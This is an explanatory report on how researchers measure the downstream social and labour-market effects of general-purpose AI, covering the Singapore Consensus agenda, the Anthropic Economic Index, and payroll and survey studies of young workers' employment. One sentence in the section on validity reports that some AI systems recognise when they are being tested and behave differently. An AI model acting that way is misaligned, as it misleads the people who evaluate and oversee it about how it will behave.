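# Measuring the effects of general-purpose AI on society

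## What the Singapore Consensus asks for, and why model tests cannot supply it

General-purpose AI means AI systems that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents that plan and carry out work on a computer with little human supervision. A company that releases a new system usually publishes test results, such as how well the system writes code or how often it states falsehoods. These results do not show what happens once large numbers of people use the system, including whether wages change or pupils learn less. Such a change in people, firms or institutions is a *downstream impact* of AI, and researchers have no settled method for measuring one.

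An international group of AI researchers has listed this problem as a priority. On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government held a conference on AI safety with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent people. The conference led to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), published on 8 May. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, drafted it, and the participants commented over several rounds, speaking for themselves and not for their employers. It covers technical research but not policy. A second conference in May 2026 led to a revised version that July.

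### What the two texts ask for

The 2025 Singapore Consensus has three parts: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Section 1.2, in the part on risk assessment, covers downstream impact, and the contributors call assessing it one of the most central goals. They want *field tests*, which study an AI system's effects on real people, to cover deepfakes, labour, inequality, market concentration, misinformation, polarisation, privacy, mental health and education. One type is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without the system. The contributors model field testing on clinical drug trials. It would start with small controlled tests and expand in steps to everyday use, so that side effects are found along the way.

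The Singapore Consensus also asks researchers to study *usage data*, the records of what people ask AI systems to do. The company that runs a system usually holds these records. The example given is Anthropic's Economic Index. For harms that have not yet occurred, the Consensus recommends prospective risk analysis, a family of forecasting techniques from older safety fields.

Section 1.3 of the 2026 revision keeps much of this wording, but the contributors now judge the work "greatly under-emphasized" in current research. They also warn that the research leaves out many people, since an estimated 6.8 billion do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet. New examples include counts of sexual deepfakes and the monitoring of an online forum. The largest change is to societal resilience, meaning the preparation of institutions for failures and misuse, which had a single paragraph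 in 2025 and is now a fourth part of the agenda. The contributors expanded it because a year of growing incidents persuaded them that prevention alone is not enough. This part now includes the tracing of usage patterns, though the contributors admit that collecting usage data is not the same as learning about impacts from it.

For all nine subjects, the contributors say what to study but not what to count or what to compare it with, and those two choices are the hard part of the problem.

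### Three levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels at which one can evaluate an AI system, with misinformation as the example. At the level of capability, researchers test how often a model produces false statements. At the level of interaction between the system and a person, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on the reader, the application and whether a label marks the content as synthetic. At the level of systemic impact, they study whether the falsehoods damage public knowledge or trust in the media, which depends on matters outside any one conversation, such as a country's fact-checkers and its habits of sharing news.

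A *systemic effect* arises from many uses together and is not visible in any single use. Some systemic effects are too small to detect in one user. Others do not exist in one user, such as a narrowing of the range of ideas when a great many people rely on the same system. Yet when Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023, most were at the level of capability and very few were at the other two levels. They did not consider their collection complete.

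Job applications make a good test case because researchers have evidence at every level. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online market for short-term remote work, gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter to fit the job post. Employers could not tell who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined more than five million applications from the months before and after. Using the tool raised the match between letter and job post by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to it also seems to have helped applicants, raising the chance of a callback, a private conversation with the employer, by 5.2%, although that estimate is not robust. Better evidence of individual benefit comes from an older writing aid that did not use generative AI. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports a field experiment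 in which researchers offered the aid at random to some of nearly half a million jobseekers. Employers hired more of those who received the offer and seemed no less satisfied with them.

That evidence alone would have supported recommending the tool. But after its launch, the correlation between how well a cover letter fit the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers became negative. Employers relied more on reputation scores, which reward past work on the platform and so may favour established workers over newcomers.

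It is less clear how much harm follows. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the same platform and found that, before language models, employers valued an application that fitted the job one standard deviation better as much as a bid $26 lower. Afterwards that value fell sharply. Galdin and Silbert then built a mathematical model of the earlier market and simulated it without this signal. In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages on the real platform in the five months after launch. The two hiring results are compatible, because the simulated market fills only 1.5% fewer jobs, and nearly all the damage is in who gets them, which total hiring does not measure. The wage results do differ, since wages fall by 5% in the simulation. One likely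 reason is that the real tool wrote only about 17% of the letters, whereas the simulation removes the signal for everyone.

### What a measurement needs

All these figures rest on a *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it. Galdin and Silbert simulate theirs. Cui and colleagues compare the change over time among members who had the tool with the change among members who did not. Even this tidy setting is complicated by GPT-4, which could also write cover letters and which OpenAI had released one month before the button appeared. Cui and colleagues assume that GPT-4's effect had levelled off by then. If it had not, some of the effect they attribute to the button may be due to GPT-4.

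A comparison group is a good stand-in for the counterfactual only if the AI does not affect it. In the Freelancer data, well-fitted letters also lost value for people who had written theirs without the tool. An effect on people who did not use the system is a *spillover*, and it can make a benefit appear where there is none. Suppose 4,000 applicants compete for 400 callbacks and half of them have the tool. If the users get 205 callbacks and the others get 195, a researcher comparing the groups will report an advantage of 5%. But there are still only 400 callbacks, so once everybody has the tool, each half gets 200. The researcher measured the difference between the groups correctly, but it does not show that the tool would help applicants in general.

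The analogy with drug trials also weakens here. Treating one patient does not usually affect another's health, except with vaccines and infectious diseases. But in a labour market, a classroom graded on a curve or an election, one person's use of AI affects how others fare. Widening a trial step by step, as the contributors propose, therefore helps only if it eventually compares whole markets or schools, and not just more individuals.

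*Exposure* is how far a person, task or occupation is open to being affected by AI, whether or not anything has happened yet. Measuring it shows where to look for an effect, but is not evidence that there is one. For example, every applicant who relied on a cover letter was exposed to the new button, including those whose plan did not offer it, and about 35% of the members who could have used it never did.

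Another problem is *validity*, or how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test for harmful stereotypes that counted associated word pairs, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". Measures of social concepts are especially prone to poor validity, and *Position* (2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long dealt with. In the cover-letter research, Cui and colleagues measured fit by the overlap of keywords between letter and job post, a crude proxy for whether the applicant had thought about the job. Galdin and Silbert had a language model judge the fit instead. Both teams found a similar decline, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of either measure.

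Tests of models also have validity problems. According to the 2026 revision, some systems now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Better tests may fix that, but even a flawless test of the cover-letter tool would have shown only that it writes good cover letters.

### Risks that have not yet occurred

Field tests and statistics can only measure what has already happened. For harms that have not yet occurred, the contributors describe an *evidence dilemma*, a term they take from the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed scientific review chaired by Bengio. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective. If it waits for strong evidence, that evidence may arrive too late for it to prepare.

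Engineers in nuclear safety and aviation have long had to assess the risk of accidents that have never happened, and *The Singapore Consensus* lists several of their techniques. An event tree starts from one failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it holds. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end. If a pump fails once in 100 years, the backup then fails one time in 50, and the operators miss the alarm one time in 20, the bad outcome happens about once in 100,000 years. A bow-tie diagram places the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the barriers drawn in between. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise. *The Singapore Consensus* says that people who assess AI risk do not yet use such techniques widely.

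The numerical methods may not carry over well. Engineers know how often pumps fail because they have records of many pumps, but nobody has records of many societies adopting general-purpose AI. Employers and applicants also react to each other, which a model of separate failures in a chain represents badly. The Singapore Consensus cautions that quantitative methods from the insurance industry can miss risks from interactions or systemic factors. It proposes a more modest role for forecasting, which is to help show which evaluations researchers need, and says forecasts should be revised as field tests and usage data come in.

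### What developers and outsiders report

How much of this work AI companies publish depends on the kind of evaluation. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what can be evaluated in a base system, before anyone has decided how to use it, from what can be evaluated only among people. It lists seven categories for the system: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of those who label data and moderate content. It lists five for society: trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and the wider ecosystem. Labour is on both lists because the first covers the pay and conditions of people who help build the model, while the second covers everyone else's jobs.

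In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) checked what developers and outsiders had reported on each of the seven system categories. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with a new model and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. They scored each one from 0 to 3 in every category: 0 for nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. They also interviewed ten people who work for model developers.

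The developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and the third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. In a regression, the gap held in all seven categories, with the odds of a higher score between 9 and 106 times lower for developers. The way the researchers gathered their material probably explains part of the gap. They searched for third-party papers by topic, so they would rarely have found one with nothing on bias or privacy, but they included release reports regardless of content.

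The trend within companies does not have that weakness. Reporting on environmental cost fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023, and reporting on bias also declined. Meta, for instance, evaluated bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned moderation labour, which outsiders can hardly study without the company's records. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often go ahead only when they support product adoption, affect business metrics or respond to regulation.

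Reuel and colleagues scored whether a report gave details, not whether the evaluation behind it was sound. They excluded the five societal categories, reasoning that these depend on how people deploy a system. A developer could therefore score 3 in every column and still publish nothing on whether its product changes who gets hired or whom people trust.

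## Usage data: how the Anthropic Economic Index is built and what it shows

The Anthropic Economic Index, the Singapore Consensus's example of usage data, is a series of reports and public datasets on what people do with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic published the first edition in February 2025, four more by March 2026, and a sixth in June 2026. The sixth seems to be the latest, since in mid-November 2026 the Index's dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update. Anthropic has since published separate usage research, such as *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions.

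### From a conversation to a statistic

Each edition starts from a sample. For the first, Anthropic took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept only those about work, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later editions also cover coursework and personal use. The January 2026 edition used a million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat website, and a million records from the API, the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. An API record is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

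Anthropic's researchers study these conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, in which Claude reads them instead of the researchers. As Anthropic describes it, a researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the study. The tool then groups the answers, and the researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

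Anthropic connects conversations with jobs using O*NET, a US government database of more than 17,000 tasks across around 800 occupations. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Claude places each conversation within a three-level hierarchy of task groups that Anthropic built from these tasks. For instance, a request to find out why a program crashes would probably go under modifying software to correct errors, which was the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025 and made up 6% of conversations. The label describes the task, not the person, so a student's programming homework can count as a software developer's task.

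Claude also sorts conversations into five modes of use, though about 3% fit none of them. Two modes count as *automation*, in which the user hands over the task. Claude completes the task with minimal back-and-forth in directive use, while in a feedback loop the user also sends corrections, such as a request to make an email more casual. The other three count as *augmentation*, in which the user works with Claude to learn about a topic, improve a piece of work over several rounds, or get comments on work the user has already done.

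Finally, Anthropic adds up the labels and publishes the shares by task, occupation, mode and place. To compare countries, it divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scores 2.1, so it uses Claude about twice as much as expected for its working-age population.

### The five measures added in January 2026

Conversations about the same task can differ greatly. "Debugging" may mean fixing one small error or reworking an entire codebase, with very different implications for the demand for programmers. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) therefore added five measures, based on Claude's answers to nine new questions. The table shows one question for each measure, with the results for two kinds of request on Claude.ai.

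| Measure | What Claude estimates | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a professional would need without AI | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Skill level | Years of education needed to understand the prompt and reply | About 13.8 | 9.1 to 9.4 |
| Purpose | Whether the use is for work, coursework or personal | 64% work | 17% work |
| Autonomy | How far Claude makes its own decisions, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
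| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 61% | 78% |

A task can be fully automated even when it gives Claude little autonomy. For example, if somebody asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French and gives no further input, Claude does the whole task but has few decisions to make.

To check the new questions, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats, which staff were allowed to read because the users had sent in feedback. It kept the questions that gave *directionally accurate* answers, meaning that they point in the right direction even where the exact values are off. The table's finding that Claude does better on personal tasks than on software is therefore more reliable than its figure of 61% for software tasks completed.

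### What changed in June 2026

Each of the first five editions sampled conversations from a single week, which is risky because use varies with the calendar. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of use on Claude.ai, and Anthropic attributes some of the drop to winter holidays. Since the June 2026 edition, Anthropic has sampled conversations every day. In the daily samples, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, the share of tax questions was eight times its May average.

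Anthropic also began to classify what Claude produces, in more than 30 categories. It found an output in 93% of conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). These categories make it possible to compare products on the same type of output. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. Claude rates its own autonomy there 0.37 points higher, on the scale from 1 to 5, than in chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. About a third of this gap arises because people make different things with Claude Code, and the rest remains when the output is the same. For a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt.

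Claude Code often uses more capable models, but this does not explain the whole gap either, because a difference of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model. Anthropic compared sessions rather than the same people's use of both products, so some of the gap may come from the kind of person who chooses Claude Code.

The June edition also includes the first results of a survey that Anthropic linked to respondents' use of Claude. Anthropic invited a random sample of users, took up to 20 recent sessions from each person who answered, and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. More than a third predict that AI could handle most of their work within a year, and 10% think they are likely or very likely to lose their job in that time.

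Respondents with a higher share of automated sessions more often expected AI to have a positive effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning at work. It is unclear whether delegating brings benefits that make people hopeful or hopeful people delegate more. Anthropic tested the second explanation by adjusting for how long each person had used Claude.ai, as a rough stand-in for enthusiasm. The pattern hardly changed, but Anthropic accepts that this does not rule the explanation out. Heavy delegators also reported learning as much as everyone else, but people are bad at noticing the gradual loss of a skill, and Anthropic makes a similar caveat.

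### Observed exposure

The Index also supplies data for *observed exposure*, a score for how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced the score in *Labor market impacts of AI* to look for job losses where AI is in use. They have found no systematic rise in unemployment there so far.

They begin with theoretical exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if it scores above 0 and Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it. They then give automated use full weight and augmentation half weight, and average over the occupation according to how much time workers spend on each task. In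 simplified form:

observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × weight)

Here the weight is 1 for a covered task that people automate, 0.5 for one they do together with Claude, and 0 for a task that is not covered. Suppose workers in an occupation spend 50% of their time on data entry, which they automate; 30% on letters, which they write with Claude's help; and 20% on meetings, which are not covered. The occupation's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, or 65%.

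For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Anthropic concludes that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability and suggests reasons such as legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it.

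But some of the gap comes from how the score is built. A task that every programmer does together with Claude still counts only half, and work done with ChatGPT or Copilot does not count at all. The theoretical ratings also describe the language models of early 2023, so a task that Eloundou and colleagues judged infeasible then adds nothing to observed exposure, even if people now use Claude for it. Such tasks, however, made up only 3% of the use Anthropic observed.

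Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgment calls at every step, including how much more automation should count than augmentation. They tried many alternatives, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This is reassuring about the weights, but every alternative used the same records of Claude use and the same kind of feasibility rating. Those ratings measure theoretical exposure, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that a score built partly from theoretical exposure cannot serve as independent evidence that people have adopted AI.

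### Claude's users are not the workforce

Computer and mathematical workers make up roughly 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey but 4% of US employment. Women make up only 12% of respondents. The task label on a session doesn't reliably indicate the user's occupation. Managers are 23% of respondents, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things.

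In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much this skew matters to economists who use such data. They built ten versions of an exposure score, changing only the source of the conversations, and ran the same analysis of US employment with each. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment when the conversations came from Claude's consumer products, but the sign of the estimate reversed when they came from Claude's business customers.

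Yin and Ogut then corrected for the skew by dividing each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 3.4% of employment, a ratio of about nine, while food preparation workers account for 0.7% and 8.8%. After the correction, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, shrank by 42%.

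The 93% may not fully apply to observed exposure as Anthropic publishes it. Yin and Ogut's score rises with an occupation's share of conversations. Massenkoff and McCrory check only whether use of a task passes a minimum, so a large number of coding chats should distort their score less. But the minimum also distorts the score. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and bartenders, have an observed exposure of zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's records. Much of their work is physical, but a zero could also mean that people in those jobs have not taken up Claude. Yin and Ogut's correction is incomplete too, since it adjusts for which occupations use Claude but not for which of their tasks people bring to it.

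Anthropic itself cautions that the Index describes how people use Claude and not the whole labour market.

### When the mix of conversations changes

Even if a researcher cares only about Claude's users, a trend in the Index can mislead. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 chats are about coding, and that 60% of the coding chats and 40% of the others are automated. That makes 240 + 240 = 480 automated chats, or 48%. Programmers then move 300 of their coding chats to another product. If 60 of the remaining 100 are automated, the overall share falls to (60 + 240) / 700, or about 43%, even though the automated share of each kind of chat is the same as before.

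*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that coding is moving from Claude.ai to the API, which carries much of the traffic from Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. If people delegate more once they switch to Claude Code, as the June figures suggest, automation could fall on Claude.ai while rising overall. Claude Code also splits a job into many small API calls, which Claude then labels as separate tasks, so task counts from the two products are not directly comparable.

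Changing the model that classifies conversations can also move the figures. Automated use of Claude.ai rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to 49% that August, then fell to 45% in November. Anthropic found the fall across many kinds of work, which suggests that coding moving elsewhere was not the main cause. Over the same three months, however, Anthropic replaced its classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, with Sonnet 4.5. It says such a change usually has modest effects, but a modest effect could account for some or all of a four-point fall. Running both models on the same sample would show how much of the fall came from the new classifier.

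### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript doesn't show what happened after the conversation, so Claude has to judge from the text alone whether it succeeded. It may miss an error in its own code for the same reason it made the error. Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, compared with 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify and correct as they go. The API figure may also be lower because an API record is often a fragment, so Claude cannot see whether the task was finished later.

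People who had signed up at least six months earlier had success rates about five percentage points higher than newer users, or about three points higher when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better. But the gap could also arise because people who got poor results stopped using Claude, and Anthropic notes that its sample does not include people who left.

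Transcripts cannot be used to measure downstream impact, even if we could judge perfectly whether each task succeeded. On Freelancer.com, usage data would have shown thousands of successfully written cover letters, but not that employers had stopped giving them much weight.

Claude may also sort conversations incorrectly. Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its staff revise their questions over several weeks. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, run their own studies with the tool, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. METR found that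 Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take correlated with known times from an earlier study of software developers, which supports the time estimates but not the success ratings.

### Other companies, public chats and surveys

OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies, whose methods are compared in *Where can AI be used?* OpenAI classified about a million ChatGPT conversations and Microsoft about 200,000 Copilot conversations. Both used a language model to match conversations to O*NET, as Anthropic does, but they matched them to broader work activities instead of single tasks. OpenAI's public figures for 2025 cover only 41 activities, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as a considerable limitation for estimating the exposure of particular jobs. ChatGPT data are therefore a useful but coarse check on whether Claude's users are unusual.

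All three companies also decide what to release. Anka Reuel, who led the research on developers' reports described above, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that no independent source exists to corroborate what the companies release. She co-leads the AI Observatory, which has pooled 24,521 conversations with 52 models from several companies, all shared with consent by about 5,000 users. Outsiders can check its classifications against the text, which they cannot do with the Index. But the collection is about a fortieth the size of one Anthropic sample, and people who agree to share may not be typical users.

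Surveys of the general population include people who do not use AI, so they can measure rates of use that no company could work out from its own logs. The September 2025 edition of the Index cited one such rate when it noted that 40% of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023 (Anthropic, 2025). The US Census Bureau now asks about AI in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, and academic economists also run a national survey. Yin and Ogut point out that a single round of these surveys is often too small to give reliable rates for individual occupations, and that the answers contain much less detail about tasks than the companies' records do.

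## Employment statistics: testing whether AI has changed jobs

Usage data can show that people hand a task to AI, but not whether employers then hire fewer people to do it. To find that out, economists use payroll records and household surveys. They can learn little from total employment alone, because interest rates, trade policy and the business cycle also affect it. Most therefore compare workers in occupations more exposed to AI with workers in less exposed occupations.

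### Difference-in-differences

The standard method for this comparison is *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in employment in the exposed group and subtracts the change in the less exposed group over the same period. If employment grew by 2% in the exposed group and by 5% in the less exposed group, the estimate is minus 3 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed employment equally in both groups, such as a recession that eliminated the same share of jobs in each.

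The remaining difference between the two groups is the effect of AI only if they would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand, but something else may still have affected one group more at about the time AI arrived.

The estimate also doesn't show how many jobs were lost, because it measures only the change in exposed employment relative to unexposed employment. Suppose there are 100 workers in exposed occupations and 100 in unexposed ones, and five move from exposed to unexposed jobs. Exposed employment falls by 5% and unexposed employment rises by 5%, so the estimate is −5 − 5 = −10 points, even though 200 people still have jobs. The estimate would also be −10 points if ten exposed workers lost their jobs and nobody moved, but total employment would then fall to 190. The method cannot distinguish these cases because in the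 first one AI also changed employment in the comparison group.

Employment in an occupation can grow and still decline relative to employment in others. In the year to July 2026, employment grew by 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and by 1.1% in the least exposed, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly series based on records from the payroll company ADP.

### Young workers in US payroll records

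The best-known evidence of an effect also comes from ADP's records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to their less exposed peers. In an August revision with data up to June 2026, they put the shortfall at 19% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

The new figure comes from a sample of firms that stay in the data throughout and together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by theoretical exposure to AI and divide them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 workers of this age in the most exposed occupations in November 2022, there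 were therefore about 89 in June 2026. If their employment had grown as it did in the less exposed occupations, there would have been about 110, so the shortfall is about 19%.

The 16% and 19% declines can't be compared directly, because the 16% came from a regression that adjusts for each firm's own ups and downs, whereas the 19% is a simple comparison of totals. By that simple comparison, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

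Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths. Employment fell by 11% in those fifths, to about 51, and rose by 10% among the other 43, to about 47, which leaves 98. That is still a poor result given that employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

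Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by 4%, compared with 6% across the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no widespread displacement. They also find little difference in base pay, though their data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed occupations.

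Two further patterns suggest that AI plays a part. Using the Anthropic Economic Index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude's users mostly automate tasks, but not where they mostly work with Claude. The decline was steepest in the US states that use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed fifth. However, both findings rely on data from Claude's users, who are not typical, and states that adopt AI early differ from the rest in other ways.

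### Other explanations for the gap

Critics have proposed several other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three of them by comparing occupations that are alike in the relevant respect. The table gives the estimated gap, in percentage points, in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What the comparison holds constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
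|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so they are an obvious alternative explanation for the gap. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction work, tend to have little exposure to AI, and controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the result. The sensitivity measure, however, is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

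Remote work could partly explain the link between AI exposure and employment, because new staff may learn less when their colleagues are at home. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work weakens the link considerably. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link remained. They suspect that the different data explain the different results, but the question remains open.

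Controlling for education reduces the estimate by half or more. If something other than AI hurt graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are of limited use in choosing between these explanations, because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in each of the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. With all three controls in place, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

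The assumption of parallel trends is also doubtful. During the pandemic, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, and they have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic boom by late 2022, and that a return to normal would have stopped there. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline is a correction after the pandemic, but it does not rule out some other change that has affected young office workers since 2022.

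A final objection is that the firms in the payroll sample are not typical, because they are larger than average and the method keeps only those that survived. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the payroll data show 13.2. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, and the Census Bureau's recent changes to the survey's weights may explain some of that difference. But if young people who would once have joined a large firm now join a small or new one, the payroll sample would show a fall in their employment even though they found work.

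Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. They also acknowledge that their estimates adjusted for firm-level shocks, the type behind the original 16%, were sensitive to improvements in their data processing.

### Why unemployment has not risen

Other economists have looked for effects on unemployment, which is closer to what most people fear. They mainly use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate.

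Massenkoff and McCrory use "observed exposure" to measure the tasks people already do with Claude. They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest exposure and the 30% with none. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, but they estimate that their method could only detect a difference of about one percentage point or more. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3%, so they could have missed a rise to 3.5%.

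Survey data show a sign of reduced hiring among young workers. Since ChatGPT's release, 22- to 25-year-olds have started jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, while older workers show no such drop. The result is only just statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. But it is consistent with the payroll data, even though it comes from a different source and uses a different measure of exposure.

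Hiring can fall without unemployment rising in the same occupations. The survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so it doesn't assign a graduate who has never had a job to any occupation. Some people who aren't hired stay in their current job, take a different one or return to education, so they don't count as unemployed.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided the problem of missing occupations by studying all recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They looked at June, July and August 2026, because graduate unemployment is nearly two points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. They also used a broader definition of unemployment that includes people who want a job but aren't actively looking, which raises the rate by almost two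 points. Unemployment did not rise significantly under either definition, whether compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since 2022. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years, and if AI had already made it harder to find work in 2024 and 2025, those summers are a poor baseline. They chose these years because economists disagree about when AI use became widespread, and because the pandemic makes earlier years hard to use. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work, which somewhat supports the rival explanation.

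An average over all graduates can also hide a large effect on some of them. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares graduates by subject and finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for those with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If these graduates were a tenth of the total, their fall in employment would lower the rate for all graduates by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss. Employment rates also don't capture moves into lower-paying work, since a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

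The same arithmetic applies to an analysis published on 14 October 2026 by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI. This mix is worth tracking because any major restructuring of the economy should eventually alter it. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a sharp change in where they work would hardly show in a national total.

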